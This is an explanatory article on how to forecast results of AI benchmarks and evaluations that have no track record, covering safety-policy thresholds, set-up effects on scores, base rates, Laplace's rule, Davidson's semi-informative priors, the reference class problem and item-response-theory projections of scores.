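# Forecasting the results of AI evaluations that have no track record

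## What is being forecast, and what data is missing

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which have a fixed set of tasks and produce a numerical score. Others are trials in which one group of people works at a task with AI help and another works without it, and researchers measure the uplift, meaning the improvement in success that comes with the help. Forecasting an evaluation means putting a probability on its result before anyone knows it, for instance a 30% chance that a model will score at least 60%. Forecasters in most fields start from the results of similar past cases. A new test has no past results of its own, and researchers disagree about what a forecaster should do instead.

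### Who asks for such forecasts

Forecasts of evaluation results are mostly for people who need time to prepare. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares the policies of a dozen developers. Most of these policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm unless the developer adds new safeguards. The developer compares evaluation results with these thresholds. Safeguards take time to build, so a developer that learns only from the evaluation itself that a model has crossed a threshold has no time left to build them.

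Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on a forecast of how fast models will improve. It defines "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a way the company has analysed, such as by helping with a cyber attack. Google assesses a new frontier model against these levels before its first external release, but does not repeat the whole assessment for every later version. It therefore also sets "alert thresholds", which flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. How low a threshold must be depends on the expected pace of progress. As an invented example, suppose the critical level is 60 points on a test and the next assessment is three months away. If models gain 4 points a month, the threshold must be 48 points or lower. If they gain 8 points a month, it must be 36 or lower. In practice, Google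 draws on expert assessments as well as test results. It may also test more often or move the thresholds if faster progress makes its "safety buffer" too thin.

Forecasters can have little time between the first warning and the result. On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published 25 days later, confirmed that the model had reached that level. In between, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework that contains the level, so a forecaster had to allow for changes to the definition as well as to the model.

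Governments want the same warning. A European Commission taskforce on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI discussed how to estimate when models will reach riskier capability levels, and whether to combine the companies' estimates into one industry view, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. OpenAI has proposed that every developer show sufficient safeguards before it passes each successive threshold, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Under such a rule, a developer whose forecast was wrong might have to hold back a finished model until its safeguards were ready.

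### What a score depends on

In a hypothetical example, an institute announces a benchmark of 200 tasks. In each task, an AI system reads the record of a failed laboratory experiment and has to find the mistake. The institute has not yet tested any system on the benchmark. A forecasting website asks whether a certain developer's next large model will score at least 60%, according to a result the developer publishes before the end of the year. The website also sets the rules for resolution, which is when someone decides what the true answer was.

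Resolving a forecasting question can require judgment, and the result can be wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites mistaken or controversial resolutions on the prediction market Polymarket, and an error rate of 1 to 5% in earlier work that used an AI search tool to resolve questions.

The answer to the website's question depends on the model, the version of the test, the test set-up (the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget that the model gets), the scoring method and the developer's decision to publish, so a forecast of the score has to account for all five. The developer may also release a weaker model than people expect, or none before the deadline.

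Evaluations change versions often, and the answer to a question about which model will lead can depend on the version used. For example, the firm Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on version 4.3, according to the firm's September 2026 post *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*. On version 5, Astra scored 57 and Fable 5.1 scored 49, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

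The set-up can matter far more than that. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports one model's results on a benchmark of game-like environments that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested the model with two harnesses (software that passes tasks to the model and manages what it retains). In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At the same "high" setting for reasoning effort, Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

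The effect of the effort setting depended on the harness. Going from medium to maximum effort raised the score from 38.6% to 62.7% in the Standard harness, but only from 98.4% to 98.6% in the other. So a forecaster cannot estimate the effect of effort once and add it to the score for any harness. The effort setting would also have determined whether a forecast that Astra would reach 60% in the Standard harness was correct, because the score at the setting just below maximum was 59.3%.

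Benchmarks differ in what counts as solving a task. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces a benchmark of 544 elementary prompts that measures whether a model gets a task, and slight variations of it, right every time. Other benchmarks give credit for a single success. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each laboratory task on any attempt, and attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in five attempts on about 99.999% of tasks (1 − 0.1⁵), but on all five attempts for only about 59% (0.9⁵). If the question is whether the model will score at least 60%, the answer is therefore yes when one success is enough and no when all five attempts must succeed.

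The developer must also publish the score. Organisations like to announce scores at product launches, as ARC Prize noted when it set up a scheme to verify such claims with an outside academic panel. A developer with a poor result can keep quiet, so published scores are probably better than the full set. If the developer publishes nothing in time, the website's rules also count that as a "no". If a forecaster thinks the developer is 50% likely to publish in time, and that a published score would be 60% likely to clear the bar, the forecast for the question as worded should be 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. A forecaster who considers only the model's ability will give a much higher number.

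### Four states of the evidence

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in past cases of the same kind, and those cases are called the reference class. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* contrasts questions about interest rates or temperatures, which have long data series and clear base rates, with questions about new political situations, which have little data. Good Judgment sells the forecasts of superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. It therefore has a commercial interest in arguing that questions with little data need people, but the distinction holds regardless.

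For AI evaluations, the data comes in four states:

| Case | What exists on the day of the forecast | Base rate from the test itself? | Can anyone check the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several past scores | Results from a run of earlier models | Yes, but models keep improving | Yes |
| One past score or none | A working test, with a first result at most | No | Yes, once a new result is out |
| Designed but never run | A plan, perhaps a set of tasks | No | Only if someone runs the test and releases the result |
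| Hypothetical result | A supposed score, such as 90% | No | Only if the supposed score occurs |

Even several past scores are hard to use as a base rate. A base rate assumes that past cases resemble the next one, but each new AI model is built to differ from its predecessors. ARC Prize launched its benchmark in March 2026 with *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the foundation's paper of that month, *ARC-AGI-3*, reported that the best AI system scored below 1%. Less than six months later, Astra scored a record 62.7% in the Standard harness. No earlier model had scored that high, so the base rate for such a score had been zero. For this reason, forecasters who have a series of scores tend to fit a trend to them.

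A series of past scores also goes out of date. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and people checked. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. Researchers then write a harder test, and the forecaster again has one score or none.

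A test with no AI scores may still have been tried on people, which gives a forecaster useful evidence that its tasks can be solved. Human participants could solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, for example. Nobody has run the laboratory benchmark, so there is no such evidence for it. Some of its 200 tasks may turn out to have no clear answer, the institute may change the scoring after a pilot, or the money may run out. If the test never takes place, nobody can check a forecast of the model's score.

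A forecast that depends on a hypothetical result usually can't be checked. For example, someone might ask whether the developer would restrict access to a model within a month if it scored 90% on the laboratory benchmark. If the model scores 70% instead, there will never be an outcome to compare with the forecast.

### Scoring a probability

Where a question does resolve, the usual mark is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Say that the forecaster believes there is a 30% chance that the developer will publish a score of 60% or more. If she reports 30%, she scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if it happens and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it doesn't. Weighting these by her own belief gives the score that she should expect:

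0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21

If she hedges and reports 50%, she scores 0.25 either way. If she puts on a show of confidence and reports 10%, she should expect 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01, which is again 0.25. The general rule, for a belief *q* and a report *p*, is

expected score = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first part is uncertainty about the world, which the forecaster can't change by reporting a different probability. The second part is a penalty for reporting anything other than her belief, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster was on the right side of 50%, is not strictly proper, because reports of 1% and 49% get the same score.

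The first part of the formula also makes Brier scores hard to compare between sets of questions. Someone who always states the correct base rate will average 0.25 on events with a 50% chance and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance, so a low average may only mean that the questions were easy. Paleka and colleagues work through a set that is half one kind and half the other. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the even-odds questions averages about 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate for the rare events but averages 0.15 on the even-odds questions gets a better overall score, about 0.1.

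A single outcome is very weak evidence of skill. Suppose the true chance of a high score on the laboratory benchmark is 30%, and one forecaster says 30% while another says 80%. Three times in ten the event happens, and the second forecaster then gets the better score, 0.04 against 0.49, despite being badly wrong. More questions help, but slowly. Over twenty independent questions, each with a true chance of 30%, a forecaster who always says 50% will still tie or beat one who always says 30% about 23% of the time.

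Good Judgment gives an example from ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores forecasts by people and AI systems as the questions resolve. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecaster median on the benchmark's preliminary leaderboard. By April, after more questions had resolved, only one did, and Good Judgment attributed the earlier lead to "noise in a small sample".

Twenty questions about AI evaluations are also unlikely to be independent. If progress speeds up, scores will tend to rise on many benchmarks together, and a forecaster who assumed fast progress will be right about most of the questions because of that one guess. Paleka and colleagues describe the same problem with elections. A forecaster who treats one winner as certain, and answers every political question accordingly, is more likely to rank first than an honest one who averages over both possibilities.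 The winner of a 2022 contest admitted to choosing his answers to maximise his chance of winning, which made each one somewhat less accurate.

All this matters more because forecasters don't have thousands of resolved forecasts to learn from. Sarma and colleagues list this lack among the main weaknesses of forecasting human-level AI, and it also applies to tests that nobody has run. Forecasters therefore cannot yet use past accuracy to decide how to reason about something like the laboratory benchmark, and they hold four competing views. Some believe they can always find a base rate if they look widely enough for similar cases. Others project the score from other measurements, often through a latent capability, a single estimated ability that explains a model's scores on many benchmarks. A third group works from causes and from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities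 from specialists. A fourth group denies that any single probability is justified.

They disagree about how accurate such forecasts have been and whether anybody can use the answers to conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another occurs. They also disagree about how the form of a question changes what the number means. For instance, a panel-share question asks what percentage of a panel will later choose a given answer. A reply of 30% means that 30% of the panel is expected to choose that answer, not that the answer has a 30% chance of being true.

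## The view that a base rate can always be built from similar cases

Nobody has run the laboratory benchmark, but there are many other hard benchmarks, and a forecaster can look up how quickly AI systems passed them. Some forecasters think this is always the right place to start, even when the exact event has no history. They ask how the new case differs only after they have looked at similar ones.

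### Why start with other cases

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished "singular" information about the case itself, such as the plot of a new novel, from "distributional" information about similar cases, such as the sales of other novels. They argued that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is thin and unreliable. This makes plans too optimistic. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, no workers strike and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but if there are ten independent problems, each with a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A planner who asks how long similar projects usually take doesn't have to list the possible problems, because past completion times already include the delays they caused.

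Similarly, a forecaster who considers only the laboratory benchmark has to remember to account for each possible problem, such as a late model release, faulty tasks or unpublished scores. The record of earlier benchmarks already reflects these problems and any others she would have forgotten.

Kahneman and Tversky thought that some problems, such as predicting the date of a cure for leukaemia, were "essentially unique" and had no suitable class of similar cases, so experts had to judge them using only information about the particular case. They also suggested getting round the difficulty by changing the quantity being predicted. For example, the costs of developing two very different products are hard to compare, but the percentages by which they go over budget are easier to compare. They presented all this as suggestions for better practice, which nobody had yet evaluated systematically.

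*Superforecasting* (2015), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, treats uniqueness as a matter of degree and recommends looking for comparison classes even for events that seem to have no precedent. Superforecasters, whom Tetlock's research first identified, tend to work this way. But they also revise their forecasts often and share information in teams, so their accuracy doesn't show how much this habit contributes.

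Green and Armstrong (2007) tested a version of the method in *Structured analogies for forecasting*. Experts listed past situations that resembled the target, rated how similar each one was, and matched each situation's outcome to a possible outcome of the target. An administrator, rather than the expert, then turned these answers into a forecast, for instance by taking the outcome that the most similar case implied. This makes it harder for experts to pick an analogy to suit a conclusion they have already reached.

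The experts predicted the decisions people made in eight conflict situations. Their forecasts were right 32% of the time without the procedure, little better than chance, and 46% of the time with it. The figure was 60% among experts who could think of two or more analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Those experts may have known more, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the procedure. Predicting what people will decide in a conflict is also very different from predicting a model's score.

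### Building a rate for a new benchmark

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, describes how to forecast without a perfect reference class. The forecaster lists several classes that seem relevant, estimates a rate from each, and weights the rates by how relevant each class seems. In Kahneman and Tversky's method, the forecaster finally adjusts the estimate for the case in hand.

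A forecaster might ask whether any AI system will score above 50% on a hard new benchmark within a year of its launch. Four well-known benchmarks are obvious candidates for the reference class: the second and third versions of ARC Prize's ARC-AGI; FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI; and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions from many academic fields.

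| Benchmark | Launch | First score above 50% | Within a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | December 2025 | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | By September 2026 | Yes |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | Uncertain | Unknown |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | July 2025, on part of the test | Depends on the rules |

ARC-AGI-2 is the clearest case, because ARC Prize itself verified a score of 54% in December 2025. ARC-AGI-3 counts because of Astra's record in the Standard harness, though the same model fell short of 50% at medium effort. xAI announced in July 2025 that its Grok 4 Heavy model had scored just over 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, but the model had tools and the figure covered only the questions without images. It scored about 44% on the full set. For FrontierMath Tier 4, the table does not show whether the first score above 50% came before July 2026.

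So between two and four of the four benchmarks crossed in time, a rate of anywhere from 50% to 100%. Nobody should conclude from four cases that a crossing is certain. A common correction for small samples is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count:

| Class | Crossed within a year | Simple rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two ARC-AGI tests | 2 of 2 | 100% | 75% |
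| FrontierMath Tier 4 and Humanity's Last Exam | 0 to 2 of 2 | 0–100% | 25–75% |
| All four | 2 to 4 of 4 | 50–100% | 50–83% |

A bigger problem with this class is that all four benchmarks are famous. Developers work on famous benchmarks and announce their scores, which makes a recorded crossing more likely. But a benchmark often becomes famous because the best models fail it badly at first, which makes an early crossing less likely. I can't see how to work out the net effect without a list of all the hard benchmarks launched in the same period, including the forgotten ones.

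Suppose, as an invented example, that such a list has 20 benchmarks. Three of the four famous ones crossed the threshold within a year, but only four of the 16 obscure ones did, so the overall rate is 7 in 20, or 35%. If nobody tested a new model on eight of the obscure benchmarks, leaving those out raises the rate to 7 in 12, or 58%. When the question requires a published score, the forecaster should use 35%, because a question about an untested benchmark resolves as "no". The 58% is closer to the truth about what models can do.

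The laboratory benchmark has little in common with ARC-AGI's puzzles, it has more in common with tests of expert knowledge, and it might well end up obscure. A forecaster could give these three classes weights of 10%, 50% and 40%. With rates of 75%, 50% (the middle of the corrected range) and 25%, she gets

0.1 × 75% + 0.5 × 50% + 0.4 × 25% = 42.5%

A colleague who prefers weights of 40%, 40% and 20% gets 55% from the same data.

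### Adjusting for the case in hand

Suppose she then reads a few sample tasks and they look easy for a model. How far should she move? Kahneman and Tversky's answer depends on how good such impressions usually are. In their example, an editor expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. He thinks he could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time. Doubling that share and subtracting one gives 0.6, a rough measure of how well his predictions track outcomes (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). He should therefore keep only 0.6 of the gap between his guess and the average:

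4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

For the laboratory benchmark, suppose the best scores on similar tests after a year average 45%, with a standard deviation of 25 points. If these scores follow a bell curve, about 42% of them exceed 50%. The forecaster's impression is that a model will score 75%, but she would correctly pick the higher-scoring of two benchmarks only 65% of the time. Her measure is 0.3, so her best guess moves three-tenths of the way from the average to her impression, which gives 45 + 0.3 × 30 = 54%.

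Kahneman and Tversky multiply the width of the class's range by √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. With *r* at 0.3, the standard deviation falls only from 25 points to about 24, and the chance of passing 50% is roughly 57%. Her impression has moved the forecast by 15 percentage points, much less than if she had trusted her guess of 75%.

### Laplace's rule

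When no similar benchmark has a usable record and the forecaster knows only that every attempt so far has failed, the usual tool is a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Laplace assumed that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and that, before the first attempt, all values of *p* between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging over all values of *p* gives

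∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1)

By the same calculation, the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing this by the first result gives the chance that the next *m* trials fail, given that the first *n* did:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

The chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is whatever remains:

*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

On launch day there are no failures, so *n* = 0 and the formula becomes *m*/(*m* + 1). If a trial is one year, the chance of success in the first year is 1/2, or 50%. If a trial is one model release, and developers will release ten models that year, the chance is 10/11, or 91%. Both estimates use the same information about the benchmark and differ only in how the forecaster divides the year into trials.

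Davidson found the same fault when he applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. The rule gives a 91% chance that researchers would have built AGI in the first ten years of trying if each trial lasts one year, 83% if it lasts two years, and 99% if it lasts one month.

The answers disagree because each way of counting implies a different assumption about the whole period. Laplace's rule also makes an odd assumption about *p*. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession*, an online forum post, points out that the rule treats *p* as equally likely to fall between 0 and 0.0001 as between 0.3456 and 0.3457. Many processes rarely succeed, so the very low range deserves more weight.

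The choice of what to count as a trial matters less when the record of failure is longer. If models have failed in 20 releases over eight quarters, and releases continue at ten a year, the chance of a success in the next year is 10/(20 + 10 + 1), or 32%, when each release is a trial, and 4/(8 + 4 + 1), or 31%, when each quarter is. The chance is still noticeably lower when each year is a trial, at 1/(2 + 1 + 1), or 25%, because the record covers only two years.

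Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, get rid of the choice by making the trials ever shorter. If an event has not happened in a period *T*, the chance that it happens in the next period *t* becomes

1 − 1/(1 + *t*/*T*)

For the benchmark that has gone two years without a success, the formula gives a 33% chance of success in the third year. It doesn't help with a new benchmark. A week after launch, with no success so far, it gives a 98% chance of success in the next 52 weeks, and on launch day it would require dividing by zero. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule is too aggressive when the observation period is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. They recommend including that prior knowledge in the calculation.

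### Davidson's repair

Davidson does this with what he calls semi-informative priors. The forecaster makes four choices: when to start counting, what counts as a trial, how likely the first trial is to succeed, and how quickly failures should change her mind. If the first trial has a chance of 1/*N*, then after *n* failures the chance for the next one is

1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

Here *v* is the number of "virtual successes", which measures how firmly she holds her initial estimate. Suppose she starts at 1/100 and sees 50 failures. With *v* = 10 she moves only to 1/105, and with *v* = 0.1 she drops all the way to 1/600. Davidson finds both reactions unreasonable and prefers values between 0.5 and 1. With *v* = 1, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials works out as

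*m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Setting *N* to 2, a 50% chance on the first trial, gives Laplace's rule again.

The important choice is *N*, which again depends on reference classes. For AGI, Davidson looked at how long ambitious technologies had taken, how often inventions had transformed society, how many such inventions we should expect in a decade, and how long mathematical conjectures had stayed open. He settled on a chance of about 1/300 for the first year of research, which he dates to 1956. After 64 years of failure, that implies a 4% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule. The other first-year values he considered, from 1/3000 to 1/50, give chances from 0.5% to 12%. He calls his arguments from each class "fairly weak".

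For a benchmark, the repair removes the absurdity at launch. Suppose similar benchmarks suggest a 40% chance of a score above 50% in the first year. If the forecaster counts each release as a trial, and there are ten a year, she needs 10/(*N* + 9) = 0.4, so *N* is 16. If she counts each quarter as a trial, she needs 4/(*N* + 3) = 0.4, so *N* is 7. She chose these values so that both methods give 40% at launch, but the methods also agree later. If six months pass without a success, the chance of one in the rest of the year is 5/(16 + 5 + 4) when she counts releases and 2/(7 + 2 + 1) when she counts quarters, and both equal 20%.

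A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a post about Davidson's method, objected that building AGI has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. I think this is less of a problem for benchmarks, because they have a launch date, each model release is an attempt, and the forecaster can set the probability for the whole first year without any intuition about a single trial.

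The more serious weakness, which Davidson acknowledges, is that the method ignores how close each attempt came to succeeding. A model that scores 49% and a model that scores 1% each count as one failure. He accepted this for AGI because he wanted a starting point that left such evidence out. But each benchmark run shows how far a model got, and a forecaster who only counts failures discards most of that information. The method also assumes that each trial has the same chance of success, although later models are usually better. It therefore suits a newly released benchmark better than one that already has several scores.

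### Which class is the right one?

The laboratory benchmark can be classed as a hard benchmark, a biology test, a 200-task test or a test from an institute that may run out of money. Each class has a different base rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Choosing the narrowest class doesn't solve it, because a class that matches the benchmark in every respect contains only the benchmark itself, which has no results.

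Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, divides the problem into two questions. The first is which class gives an event its true probability. He thinks this question goes away once we accept that every probability is conditional on something. The probability of a result given that the evaluation is a hard benchmark and its probability given that the evaluation is a biology test are then both correct answers to different questions. The second question is which of these probabilities a forecaster should rely on, and he concedes that this problem remains.

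More data can help forecasters who use different reference classes. If two of them disagree about many cases, those cases themselves form a class, and its outcomes will show that at least one forecaster is wrong. They can correct the error and repeat the process until they disagree little. Ideally, a probability would hold up under every possible way of dividing the data, but *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) notes that nobody can find or even verify such a probability with finite data and computation. With four benchmarks, two of them uncertain, forecasters can't even reduce their disagreement much by this process.

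Defenders of reference classes have two good replies. One is to use several classes and let the spread of answers show the uncertainty. Davidson hopes that many weak arguments can together narrow the range, even though the class with the best data may be the least relevant. In his case that class was mathematical conjectures, which suggested a chance of about 1/170 a year. The other reply is that every forecaster has to choose which cases to include. Someone who projects a score from other tests must decide which tests and models to use, and an expert who relies on experience draws on remembered cases. I find this convincing as a defence against rival methods, but it doesn't make 42.5% a better answer than 55%, and some people conclude that the forecaster shouldn't give a single number.

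### Does rapid progress make old cases useless?

AI systems improve quickly, so a rate from past benchmarks may describe models that nobody uses any more. A comment on another forum post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, objects that the rule takes no account of improving technology. Across the ARC-AGI series, the time AI systems took to pass 50% fell from about five years for the first version, released in 2019, to about nine months for the second and less than six months for the third.

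Kahneman and Tversky's method already allows for some change. To predict England's share of the world market for a future transport technology, they suggested starting with its present share across many technologies and adjusting for the country's long-term trend in world trade. Another way to allow for change is to count effort instead of years. When Davidson defined a trial by the growth in researchers' work, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%, and when he used growth in computing power, it rose to 15%. Forecasts for the benchmark that survived 20 releases in two years can similarly count releases instead of years. If developers will release 20 models next year instead of ten, Laplace's rule gives 20/41, or 49%, instead of 32%.

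The share of new benchmarks that models beat within a year may also be steadier than the scores themselves. Designers build each hard benchmark from tasks that current models fail, so the tests get harder as models improve. If the tests got harder at the same rate as models improved, the chance of models beating a new test within a year would stay about the same, however fast that rate was.

The three ARC-AGI tests suggest that they have not kept pace, but three cases are very few. If the forecaster counts the tests equally, the rate is 67%, because two of the three were beaten within a year. If she halves a test's weight for every year of its age, the 2019 version counts for almost nothing and the rate rises above 99%, but it rests on fewer than two tests' worth of evidence. With AI benchmarks, she can't get enough data without including cases that are too old to be relevant. In practice,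 her forecast will depend more on how fast she thinks models are improving than on the base rate.

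## The view that scores can be projected from other measurements

The laboratory benchmark has no scores, but the models that will be tested on it already have scores on dozens of other tests, and models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Some forecasters therefore think that there is usually data for forecasting results on a new test. They estimate a model's ability from its scores on other tests, estimate how hard the new test is, and calculate the model's likely score from the two estimates.

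### How well one test predicts another

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a table of public scores with a row for each of 188 models and a column for each of 316 benchmarks. Only 4,493 of the 59,408 cells (7.6%) are filled, because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. After some filtering, the table was "effectively rank-2", meaning that two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark are enough to approximate most of the scores. That could not happen if the benchmarks all measured unrelated skills.

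For *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), researchers hid half of each model's scores on a set of benchmarks for AI agents and predicted them from the other half. They could predict one benchmark's scores from another's to within about 6 percentage points. Some benchmarks were much harder to predict, which the researchers took as a sign that those benchmarks measure something the others miss. A forecaster can't know in advance whether a new benchmark will be one of them.

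### A single number for ability

The usual way to turn this pattern into a forecast is to give each model a latent capability. The formula comes from item response theory, which exam designers developed to compare students who had sat different papers:

logit(*p*) = *a*(*θ* − *b*)

Here *p* is the expected score as a fraction, *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the test's difficulty and *a* is the slope. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so the same formula solved for the score is

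*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. As ability rises, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0% and 100% and steepest in the middle.

The slope depends largely on how much the questions vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test whose questions are all about equally hard separates models sharply, but only if their abilities are close to that level, while a mixture of easy and hard questions gives a gentler slope and covers a wider range. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on Epoch's scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, so a model must gain about 35 points of ability to raise its score from 20% to 80%. The first ARC-AGI test has a slope of 0.21, so the same rise takes about 13 points.

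Nobody can observe ability or difficulty directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated them from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It used least squares to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the formula's predictions as close as possible to the real scores. The fit did not use data on when each model came out or how much computing power went into it.

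This works because the same models take several tests. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.15. One model scores 50% on the first test, so its ability equals that test's difficulty. It scores 18% on the second, and since logit(0.18) is about −1.5, the second test must be 1.5/0.15 = 10 points harder. If another model has taken only the second test and scored 50%, its ability must be 10 points higher than the first model's.

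Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the researchers have to choose reference points for the scale. Epoch AI now publishes an index that uses this approach, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Ho and colleagues found that the formula explained, on average, 71% of the variation in past scores for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. But on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better and several Claude models did worse. A forecaster who knows which company will build the model should therefore look at that company's record on similar tests as well as the model's overall ability.

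New tests can also be only loosely related to general ability. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), models had to predict the later course of a computer strategy game. The researchers ranked 30 models by their results, and the ranking's correlation with Epoch's index was only 0.48. Noise in the scores probably explains some of the mismatch, but someone who had predicted the order from the index alone would have made many mistakes.

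### The unknown difficulty

Even a perfect estimate of ability gives a forecaster only half of what the calculation needs. In an example with invented numbers, the developer's next model has an ability of 167 and the laboratory benchmark has a slope of 0.15, which is between the two real slopes above.

| Difficulty *b* | *a*(*θ* − *b*) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 155 | 1.8 | 86% |
| 165 | 0.3 | 57% |
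| 175 | −1.2 | 23% |

The three difficulties span 20 points, the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. An institute that has just written 200 tasks could easily be that unsure of their difficulty.

The methods that fill gaps in the table of scores can't solve this. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) divides earlier work into two kinds. Some researchers predict a model's full score on a benchmark from its answers to a few of the questions, and others fill in missing scores from existing ones. Both approaches require that some model has already been run on the benchmark, but the table has no scores for the laboratory benchmark.

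Very low first scores may not help much either. With a slope of 0.15, a score of 1% implies a difficulty about 7.5 points higher than a score of 3% does, but on a 200-task benchmark the two scores differ by only four tasks. Near the middle of the curve, the same two percentage points would change the estimate by about half a point. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most models scored close to zero on them. If so, a forecaster who uses their estimates will expect progress on a new, hard test to come later than it does.

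### Estimating difficulty beforehand

Predicting a score from a description of the test takes the fewest resources. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), a language model reads a description of the task and the set-up, with identifying details removed, and predicts a score from 0 to 100. It must list its reasons. For example, the estimate for a multiple-choice test with five options starts at 20%, the score expected from guessing, and is lower if the subject is unfamiliar. The model must also state its confidence, in words from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

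Another option is to measure how long the tasks take people. METR defines a model's time horizon as the time skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Ho and colleagues found that their ability estimates predicted the logarithm of this horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). According to Epoch AI, when its index launched, a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. By the same rule, a test whose tasks take people twice as long should be about 5 points harder. If the institute believes that its tasks take a specialist two hours but they take four, the difficulty might be 170 instead of 165, and the expected score of the model in the table would drop from 57% to 39%.

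However, people and models find different things hard. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI's and do little better than chance on difficult science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. METR also measured its horizons mostly on software tasks. Reading the record of a failed experiment might be quick for a biologist who has made the same mistake but very hard for a model.

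A pilot avoids this problem because a model attempts the tasks. Suppose the institute picks 20 of its 200 tasks at random and gives them to an existing model with an ability of 160, and the model solves six. Its score is 30%, which has a logit of −0.85. The next model is 7 points more able. At 0.15 logits per point, that adds 0.15 × 7 = 1.05 and gives a logit of 0.20, or an expected score of 55%.

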